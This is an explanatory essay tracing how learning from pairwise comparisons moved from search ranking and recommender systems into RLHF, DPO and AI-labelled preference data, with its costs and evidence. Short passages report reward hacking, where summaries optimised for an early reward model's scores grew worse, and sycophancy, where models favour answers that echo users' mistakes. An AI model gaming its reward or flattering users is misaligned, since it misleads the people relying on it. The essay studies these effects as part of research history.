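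The skip rule avoids much of this problem, because it produces a comparison only when a user passes over a higher result. In the first phase, when judges worked from the short summaries on the results page, the rule's comparisons matched their preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, when judges assessed the pages themselves, the figures were 78.2% and 86.4%. Reversing the order of the results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy.

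The researchers also tried other ways of interpreting the same clicks. In the first phase, two variants of the skip rule did about as well as the original. Using only a user's last click matched the judges 83.1% of the time, and comparing a clicked result only with a skipped one directly above it matched them 82.3% of the time. Another rule assumed that a later click beats an earlier one, on the theory that people keep going until they find something better. It did much worse, and in the second phase it matched the judges' view of the summaries only 46.9% of the time, no better than chance.

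Clicks are less accurate than paid judges, but they are free, and by a rough calculation two comparisons from clicks carry slightly more information than one from a judge. A yes-or-no label that is right 80.8% of the time, the figure for clicks, carries about 0.29 bits, and one that is right 89.5% of the time, the figure for judges, carries about 0.51. Joachims and colleagues suggest that the "virtually unlimited quantity" of clicks might more than make up for their lower quality. The bit calculation assumes that errors are independent, however, and more clicks will not remove an error that most users share. The accuracy figures also come from a few dozen students at one university answering set questions.

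### Two ways to learn from a comparison

Standard learning algorithms could not use comparisons like these, so Joachims designed one that could. His ranking SVM adapts the support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. The ranking SVM scores each result with a weighted sum of features, such as how well the title matches the query. Training aims to score the winner of each comparison at least 1 higher than the loser. The loss for one comparison is max(0, 1 − *d*), where *d* is the winner's score minus the loser's, and a further term keeps the weights small.

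| Lead of the preferred item | Bradley-Terry probability | Logistic loss | Ranking SVM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 2 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 3 |

The two losses treat disagreement between people differently. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the logistic loss is lowest when A's score leads B's by 0.41, and if 90% do, by 2.20. The ranking SVM's loss is lowest at a lead of 1 in both cases, ignoring the term that keeps weights small. This matters little for a search engine, which only needs to put results in order. In RLHF the size of the scores matters, because training involves a tradeoff between a small chance of a very high score and a good chance of a middling one. The logistic loss probably suits RLHF better for that reason, which is unrelated to the price of data.

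Joachims tested the ranking SVM on a search engine that merged the results of Google and four rivals. About 20 people in a German university's AI group used it, and within three weeks they had made 260 queries that led to at least one click. Joachims then mixed the new ranking with Google's in a single list, without showing users which ranking each link came from. Users clicked more of the new ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, with no difference on the other 46. Because the new ranking used Google's as an input, the result suggests that clicks could improve on Google's ranking for a small group with similar interests.

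### Pairs made from ratings and purchases

Joachims had little choice but to learn from comparisons because his data came from clicks. A team at Microsoft had ratings of individual search results but chose to learn from comparisons anyway. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network that ranks search results and trains on the logistic loss. People had rated results from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one), and the team turned these ratings into pairs. About 384,000 documents, including some unrated ones that the team treated as poor matches, yielded almost 3.5 million pairs.

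The team could have trained a model to predict the ratings, as the Netflix Prize contestants did. Burges and colleagues argued that this meant solving "an unnecessarily hard problem", because users see only the order of the results. They compared RankNet with several other methods, using a standard measure on which a perfect ranking scores 1. The simplest version of RankNet scored 0.477 and a slightly larger one 0.488, while the best of the other methods scored 0.460. The comparison favours the merit account, because every method used the same data, which somebody had already paid for.

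RankNet's formula also accepts uncertain labels. If seven out of ten raters prefer A, a developer can set the target probability at 0.7. But Burges and colleagues used only wins and losses in their search experiments. Some language model developers later did much the same when they reduced an eight-point scale to a win or a loss.

Recommender systems adopted the same loss for purchases and views. *BPR* (Bayesian Personalized Ranking; Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012, first presented in 2009) assumes that a user prefers every item they have bought or viewed to every item they have not. This is a stronger assumption than the skip rule, because the user may never have come across the other item. It also turns one of the paper's datasets, 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop with 4,000 products, into about 1.7 billion pairs. The algorithm trains on randomly drawn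 pairs and usually needs only a fraction of the total.

Rendle and colleagues compared their loss, BPR, with the confidence-weighted method of Hu, Koren and Volinsky, using matrix factorization for both. One test used Netflix ratings with the stars removed, leaving only a record of which films each person had rated. BPR ranked films about as well with 8 numbers for each person and each film as the confidence-weighted method did with 128. Both methods learned from the same free data, so the cost of data cannot explain the difference. However, the test favoured BPR because it measured how often a model placed a film the person had rated above one they had not, which is very close to what BPR trains for.

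Reward models for language models also use the logistic loss, where *d* is the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the other answer. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that returns a single score, and train the whole model on comparisons.

### Whether RLHF descends from recommender systems

A shared formula is weak evidence that one method came from the other. The logistic function is a standard way to turn a number into a probability, and researchers in search and recommendation arrived at the pairwise loss in several ways. Burges and colleagues took the logistic function from earlier work on neural networks. They cite Bradley and Terry only to call the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry model "overly restrictive", because it cannot represent a completely certain ranking. Rendle and colleagues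 derived their loss from Bayesian statistics and cite Burges but not Bradley and Terry.

Citations are better evidence of influence than a shared formula. When Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from human comparisons in 2017, they credited their formula to Bradley and Terry and related it to a choice rule from psychology and to the Elo ratings used in chess. They cited none of the search and recommendation papers by Joachims, Burges or Rendle. The predecessors they named worked in preference-based reinforcement learning, where researchers train software agents from preferences because the goal is hard to express as a numerical reward.

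Several papers established that field in 2011 and 2012. Christiano and colleagues say they follow "the same basic approach" as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012), a system that learned a reward from a person's preferences between whole attempts at a task. The tasks were small, and researchers had to define the relevant features by hand. Christiano and colleagues put questions to people in a way that closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who had tested their method only on simulated answers. Also in 2012, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and two co-authors published a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences.

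Research on ranking may still have reached RLHF indirectly through this field. Two of Fürnkranz's co-authors, Cheng and Hüllermeier, had published a 2010 paper on ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. *APRIL* cites work on learning preferences from "discrete choice data", another subject with roots in psychology and economics. These links connect RLHF to the wider study of ranking and choice, but not specifically to click logs or recommender systems.

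Published histories of RLHF give recommenders almost no role. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins with a 1662 logic book's advice to weigh good and bad outcomes by their probability. It follows the idea of measurable preferences through Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and twentieth-century utility theory, and traces reinforcement learning back to control theory and experiments on animal behaviour. It cites Bradley and Terry as the source of the pairwise method. It mentions recommenders only in passing, as an earlier case in which people asked whether software should follow stated or implied preferences. Lambert's later chapter *The Nature of Preferences* keeps the same outline and adds modern deep learning as a third strand.

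The omission is not conclusive, because Lambert, Gilbert and Zick wanted to expose the assumptions built into RLHF and say they did not attempt a survey. They also say that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour and is closely related to training a reward model. So an idea can be closely related to RLHF even if papers on RLHF don't cite it.

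The two fields have some firms in common. A gift from Google helped fund a follow-up to the eye-tracking study by Joachims, Radlinski and colleagues (2007), and Laura Granka, who had worked on both, was a Google employee by then. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues worked at DeepMind. But none of the six co-wrote the papers by Joachims, Burges or Rendle, and a company as large as Google employs many people who never read each other's work. At least one researcher moved from alignment to ranking. Smitha Milli co-wrote a paper on whether robots should obey people's orders before she led the audit of Twitter's ranking.

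The evidence suggests that search ranking and RLHF took their shared formula from a common source, rather than RLHF taking it from search. Psychologists and statisticians developed the formula to model paired comparisons, and it seems to have reached RLHF mainly through preference-based reinforcement learning. Cheap data is a good explanation in web search, where Joachims devised a new method because existing ones did not work with free clicks. But RLHF probably did not get its reliance on comparisons from web search, so the low price of clicks cannot explain it.

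## How comparison labels made RLHF affordable

A reinforcement learning system may need millions of attempts, and each one needs a score. When researchers first used people to give the scores, those people had to watch the system as it learned, which limited the work to small tasks. In 2017 a team at OpenAI and DeepMind cut the human effort to a few hours by training a reward model on people's comparisons. Within five years the approach had moved from video games to chatbots.

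### Rewarding an agent as it acts

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, a method for training a software agent with human feedback. A person watches the agent play a game and presses one key to approve of what it just did or another to disapprove. The agent learns from these key presses to predict how much the trainer would approve of each possible action, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. Ordinary reinforcement learning also has to work out which earlier actions led to a delayed reward. TAMER skips this step because it relies on the trainer to consider long-term effects before pressing a key.

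In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge every move. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than people can react. TAMER therefore spread the feedback from each key press over whatever the agent had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If the agent's last four actions began 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 seconds before the key press, the latest got none of the feedback, the one before it got 25%, and the other two got 37.5% each.

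Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, while several methods that learn without a trainer had yet to learn anything. One of those methods eventually reached 586,103 lines, but it took 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent any more.

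TAMER agents learned quickly while a trainer watched. After the trainer left, they could still use what they had learned but could not improve through practice. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on Atari games, which took thousands of hours of experience to learn well, longer than anyone could watch. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same key press would mean different things at different times.

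Direct rewards can work on some harder tasks. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's score. But because people can teach the game so quickly, the result is weak evidence about tasks that take thousands of hours to learn.

### Judging pairs of short clips

Christiano and colleagues let the agent practise alone and asked people about a small sample of what it did. Three processes ran at the same time:

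1. The agent played, and used reinforcement learning to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The software took pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a contractor. The contractor chose the better clip, called it a tie, or said the two could not be compared.
3. The reward model adjusted its scores to fit all the answers so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. The team fitted these totals to the contractors' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Contractors never have to say which moment in a clip was good, because fitting the model to many overlapping judgements can reveal this. The team also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which capped the predicted probability at 95% and limited how much a single careless answer could distort the scores.

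To choose which clips to ask about, the team trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This was meant to save human effort, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

On simulated robots, 700 human comparisons produced results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced uneven results. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons that took one of them less than an hour.

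In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each, while the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. Because the labels already cost about as much as the computing, the researchers concluded that reducing the human labour further would bring diminishing returns.

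The team had to collect labels throughout training. When they collected them all at the beginning, the reward model had no data on the situations a better player would reach. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Why people compared instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. They also tested both formats with simulated judges that never made mistakes. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, apparently because rewards varied so much in size that scores were hard to predict. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. Simulated labels cost nothing in either format, so the robot result is evidence that comparisons can work better even when they are no cheaper.

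People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the time they took was roughly proportional to the length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which time was still proportional to length, to get the most information from each minute of human work.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) brought RLHF to language models. Annotators read a passage and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. Offering four options instead of two produced more judgements for the time spent reading each passage.

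An earlier version of the project asked annotators for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry up to 3.3 bits of information, compared with 2 bits for a choice among four, but the team found it hard to tell which annotators were doing good work. Two careful people could use the scale differently, and when most scores were 7 or 8, someone could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted as the model improved and annotators got used to better text. The team gave up ratings because they cost more to check, though they may have been just as cheap to collect.

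### The labels behind five language-model projects

Three later projects made the method standard for chatbots: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and Meta's Llama 2. They built on the summarization work in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

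| Project | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 5,000 for a writing style, up to 60,000 for summaries; each a choice among four | None needed | Freelancers hired through Scale AI | 38–46% (chance is 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 pairs | About 123,000 summaries that Reddit users had already written | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 72% between annotators |
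| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | 13,000 prompts | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | 73% between annotators |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 160,000 pairs | None, only a prompt with sample conversations | Crowdworkers | 63% between crowdworkers and researchers |
| Llama 2, 2023 | About 1.4 million pairs | 27,540 | Annotators from outside vendors | No comparable figure |

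The total number of human judgements rose over these years, but the number needed per attempt fell because the reward model scored most attempts. Once the method was affordable and worked, companies bought far more data. At a dollar per label, the low end of Lambert's 2026 prices, Llama 2's comparisons would cost $1.4 million, which a large company can easily pay but most university laboratories cannot.

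Projects also need labels to measure their results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a reanalysis of all the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, counts 92,842 in the training set and 84,625 in the validation set. Stiennon's team used the validation set mainly for evaluation. Counting only the training labels can therefore leave out almost half of the human judgements.

InstructGPT's team got more comparisons from each reading by having annotators rank several answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The information in these pairs is partly redundant. Nine answers can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could carry. Ouyang and colleagues found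 that the reward model overfitted (learned the training examples too closely) when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this and took less computation.

Agreement of 72% or 73%, where chance is 50%, is about the same as the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues reached with each other on some of the same comparisons. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability *p*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.73 when *p* is about 0.84.

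This calculation also helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues usually bought only one label per comparison. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. With *p* = 0.84, a majority of three is right about 93% of the time and carries about 0.64 bits. For the same money, single labels on three different comparisons carry about 0.37 bits each, or 1.1 bits in total. The team also found that removing the less confident labels, or the less reliable annotators, did not improve the reward model, so in this project, at least, having more labels was more useful than having more accurate ones.

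### Pricing a comparison and a demonstration

Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators by the hour and reported that the training data took "thousands of labeler hours". A rough estimate of the cost per label assumes a wage of $20 an hour and a 300-word Reddit post. Reading the post and two short summaries takes about a minute and a half, and comparing the summaries might take as long again. Each comparison would then take three minutes and cost $1. For 64,832 comparisons, that comes to about $65,000 and 3,240 hours, which is consistent with the reported hours.

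Writing a summary means reading the same post, then drafting and checking about 30 words. If this takes six minutes, a demonstration costs $2, only twice as much as a comparison. The gap grows with the length of the answer. Comparing two 300-word chatbot answers might take five minutes and writing one might take half an hour, so the comparison would cost about $1.70 and the demonstration $10. But a demonstration carries far more information, so a comparison isn't clearly better value.

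The reward model saves far more than this. Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning used a million attempts per run. If people had judged each attempt for a dollar, one run would have cost $1 million and taken 50,000 hours, and the team would have had to pay again each time it changed a setting. Comparisons and reward models explain well how reinforcement learning from human judgements became affordable, but less well why developers preferred it to imitating demonstrations, which doesn't require anyone to score the model's attempts.

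### How comparisons did against imitation

Stiennon and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. The supervised models learned to imitate summaries the posts' authors had written. The feedback models started from the same training and then learned from the paid comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries of a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times as large to the original authors' 43% of the time.

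The feedback models also did better at summarizing news articles, which they had not trained on. Annotators gave the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for a supervised model of the same size that was also trained only on Reddit. A supervised model trained on news summaries got 5.4, although its summaries were much longer.

In this experiment the demonstrations were cheap, because Reddit users had written them for their own reasons, and the comparisons were expensive. The comparisons gave better results, which is evidence that developers chose methods on merit and not simply because they cost least. But the demonstrations were not very good. Annotators gave a perfect overall score to only 23% of the Reddit users' summaries, compared with 45% of the larger feedback model's.

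A fairer test would have spent the same 3,240 hours on careful demonstrations, which would have produced about 32,000 of them by the estimate above. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a baseline like this but considered it "prohibitively expensive", since it would have taken about as much annotator time as they had already paid for. The cost of data therefore prevented the experiment that could best have separated the method's merit from the effect of cost.

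Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT partly on demonstrations written for the purpose. Annotators preferred the full model 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on those demonstrations. The full model had learned from the same demonstrations plus 33,000 sets of rankings, so the test shows that rankings add something, but not that they add more than an equal amount of extra writing. Reading and ranking up to nine answers can easily take as long as writing one. In the hours spent ranking, annotators might therefore have written two or three times as many demonstrations as the team had.

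InstructGPT also tested very cheap data. Ouyang and colleagues trained one model on FLAN and another on T0, two free public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples for each. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons, respectively, against the model trained on 13,000 commissioned demonstrations, despite having about 75 times as many examples. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

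In all these tests, the judges were similar to the people who had supplied the training labels, so a model could win by learning that group's quirks. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with annotators who had provided no training data and found that their preferences were about the same as those of the training annotators. They also trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of their annotators and tested them on labels from the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new annotators and 72.4% for the training annotators, so most of what the models learned was not specific to particular people, though it may still have been specific to people hired to do this sort of work.

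*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared both methods on the same data. One model learned to imitate the better text in each pair, and the other learned to score the better text above the worse one. Each model then had to pick the better text in new pairs. Learning from the comparison did much better where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer is simply right or wrong, as when computer code passes or fails its tests. Because both methods used the same pairs, this is stronger evidence for the merit of learning from comparisons than the tests on summaries and InstructGPT. But the test measured how well the models recognized good text, which the scoring model was trained to do, and a chatbot also has to write it.

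### Using free judgements to save paid ones

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which was preparing to train its own assistant, worried that high-quality human data would be expensive, so they looked for judgements that people had already made in public. Readers vote for the answers and comments they like on Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Wikipedia editors quickly undo vandalism, and each reversal shows that someone preferred the earlier text. The team turned these records into millions of pairs of better and worse texts.

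Askell and colleagues trained a model on pairs of texts from sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia before showing it any of the smaller datasets, a stage they called preference model pretraining. It worked best when the model learned to label the better text in each pair "good" and the worse one "bad", instead of learning to score one above the other. They suspected that a detailed ranking from these sources would include preferences that the model later had to unlearn.

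The team tested the result on summaries, common-sense reasoning and questions of ethics. With only 500 pairs from the new task, pretraining improved accuracy significantly for models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs the benefit was smaller, and small models gained little. Votes and reversals are therefore most useful to a developer who has a large model and can afford few labels. These results support a moderate version of the data-cost account, in which cheap data reduces the amount of expensive data a developer needs but doesn't eliminate the need for it.

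### What hurried annotators reward

Annotators preferred summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Annotators slightly preferred an even simpler method to the model's summaries, which was to copy the first three sentences of the source.

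The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also pointed out that checking for copying is very quick, so annotators who rely on it can work fast. The team had asked for labels with a very short turnaround, which made the problem harder to notice in time.

Stiennon and colleagues made comparison labeling slower and more expensive. They trained annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. Annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush. On one set of comparisons, annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

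Even these annotators tended to favour longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the advantage that the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model had over the supervised one. The reward model exaggerated the preference. In one test, annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions:

| Preferred the improved version | Other annotators | Reward model |
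|---|---|---|
| All edits | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| Edits that made the summary shorter | 76.4% | 62.6% |

Reward hacking can make such errors worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models to push an early reward model's scores progressively higher. As the scores rose, annotators liked the summaries more at first, then less.

Confident wording also sways annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how assertive the answers were and found that this changed how many factual errors annotators noticed. An annotator who has only a few minutes and cannot look up the facts may have little else to judge by.

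In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparisons and found that people were also more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that went along with a user's mistake over a correct one. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but an annotator who shares the user's mistake will not notice that the answer repeats it. The company had chosen these workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, which was easy to judge, and had not filtered them by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's.

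Quick judgements from crowdworkers were still inconsistent in 2025. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32. In the cases they examined where the crowdworkers and a language model disagreed, the researchers tended to side with the model. They suggested that the crowdworkers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on each answer.

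## Public datasets, DPO and labels written by AI

Reward models made RLHF affordable for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not for most people who wanted to study it. Lambert estimates that a serious attempt in 2023 needed a data budget of $100,000 to $1 million, which open research groups did not have. They worked mainly with comparisons that others had paid for and put online. From 2023 they also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns straight from such comparisons, and language models that could write new labels cheaply.

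### Comparisons anyone could download

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in 2022 and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. The team hoped publishing such data would become standard practice. The collection, HH-RLHF, comes from about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Each record holds a conversation and two next replies, one chosen and one rejected. AIKosh, an Indian government data catalogue, lists the licence as MIT in its entry *Anthropic HH-RLHF*. That licence lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially.

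Researchers who downloaded the file also inherited Anthropic's choices about how to collect the data. At one stage about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of it, so much of the later research on "human preferences" reflects the tastes of very few people. For the harmlessness half, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of its two replies, and the conversation continued from there. These conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations got better. Anthropic came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to collect their data differently.

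Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* without human annotators. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer. Four answers make six pairs, so the scores yield up to about 384,000 comparisons. The published count is a little lower, presumably because some answers tied.

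Cui and colleagues set their dataset beside the main public collections of human judgements:

| Dataset | Pairs | Labelled by | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant conversations | 18,000 | People | 221 |
| OpenAI's WebGPT answers | 20,000 | People | 188 |
| QA Feedback | 17,000 | People | 108 |
| OpenAI's summaries | 93,000 | People | 37 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 118,000 | People | 95 |
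| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | GPT-4 | 305 |

The largest human datasets had short answers, and one covered only summaries, so UltraFeedback contained more text and was closer to what people ask a chatbot for.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed in May 2023 that developers could train a chatbot on comparisons without a reward model. Their argument starts from the usual RLHF objective. For a prompt *x*, the model π should write answers *y* that make this quantity as large as possible:

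average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × average of log[ π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ]

Here *r* is the reward, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and both averages run over the answers that π writes. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting point, and *β* sets its strength. The best possible model has a known form:

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

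We can check this by substituting it into the objective, which becomes *β* log *Z*(*x*) minus *β* times the average of log(π/π\*). That average is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. The best model multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so nobody can compute it.

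Solving the formula for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log[ π\*(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ] + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same *Z*(*x*), and it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one comparison:

loss = −log *σ*(*β* × gap)

gap = log[ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ]

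Here *σ* is the logistic function. Computing the loss only requires running two models over a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, which are what each record in HH-RLHF contains. Training needs no reward model, and the model being trained never has to generate an answer.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer from −80 to −77 and lowered that of the rejected answer from −90 to −92. The gap between the two changes is 3 − (−2) = 5. With *β* = 0.1, the model's implied probability that people prefer the chosen answer is *σ*(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before training, the gap was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.693. The next update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.1 × (1 − 0.622) = 0.038, compared with 0.05 at the start. The weight falls slowly as the gap grows, since the probability reaches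 0.9 only at a gap of 22.

The log *Z*(*x*) term cancels only when comparing two answers to the same prompt. With a star rating for a single answer, it stays in the equation. DPO therefore has a mathematical reason to use comparisons, whatever the labels cost.

### A slow start, then many variants

DPO saved open groups much of the engineering that RLHF requires. It needs the same labels as an ordinary reward model, so the price of data cannot explain why they chose it over RLHF. But free comparison data does explain how these groups could train on preferences at all.

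Free data and a simple method were not enough by themselves to make DPO popular, though. HH-RLHF had been public for a year when DPO appeared, yet Lambert, who worked on several of the early models, recalls no clearly influential DPO model until the autumn of 2023. Then Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out and DPO spread quickly. Lambert credits a lower learning rate, meaning smaller training steps, and calls UltraFeedback the "breakout dataset". We can't separate the effects of the better settings and data because they arrived almost together. But the delay is evidence against the idea that developers adopt a method as soon as free data makes it possible.

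Many variants followed in 2024, and most used the same kind of data file. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. When a pair has a single label, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap, so a flexible model may widen it far more than one person's choice justifies. IPO instead aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2*β*). At *β* = 0.1 that is 5, so IPO would not change the gap in the example above, while DPO would keep widening it.

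SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the frozen copy of the model and compares the average log-probability per token, so length alone does not decide the score. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also drops the frozen copy. It trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, as with a demonstration, and adds a small penalty on the rejected one. A few variants need more information than the file contains. DPO with an offset, for instance, requires the preferred answer to lead by a minimum amount, and setting different amounts for different pairs requires labels more detailed than a win or a loss.

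Some of this work responded to a flaw in DPO, which rewards only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. That gap can grow while both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls from −80 to −85 and the rejected one's from −90 to −100, the gap is again 5 and the loss again 0.474, but the chosen answer is about 148 times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Lambert says the practical effect is not well understood.

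Even so, Lambert judges that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. An experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, illustrates this. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on UltraFeedback and measured its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark:

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
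|---|---|---|
| All of UltraFeedback | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| A random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| The third with good answers of similar quality | 17.7% | 25.2% |

On the full data the two methods scored almost the same, while the choice of prompts changed SimPO's result by 20 points. But the selection method favoured answers that resembled GPT-4o's, and AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's bias. With another small model, Mistral 7B, the same choice changed SimPO's AlpacaEval result by only one point.

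Free data is a likely reason so many researchers worked on the loss function, even if data matters more. Someone with a public dataset and a few graphics processors can test a new loss function in days, but testing a new kind of label means collecting those labels first.

The evidence that the field concentrated on a few datasets comes from examples, not a count of papers. Lambert wrote that UltraFeedback was arguably still the best dataset for open preference training a year after Zephyr-Beta. Tülu 3, released in late 2024, used data built with an expanded version of UltraFeedback's procedure. The first DPO exercise in the November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still uses UltraFeedback.

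### Labels from a language model

Anthropic had tried AI labels before the open groups did. *Constitutional AI* (2022) aimed to make a helpful assistant harmless without human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, called the constitution, and used it in two stages. First, the model answered a prompt, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. After several rounds of this, Anthropic trained the model to imitate the final answers. Second, a language model read two answers alongside a principle and chose the better one, with its preference measured by the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. Anthropic trained a reward model on these preferences, and the remaining steps were the same as in RLHF. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

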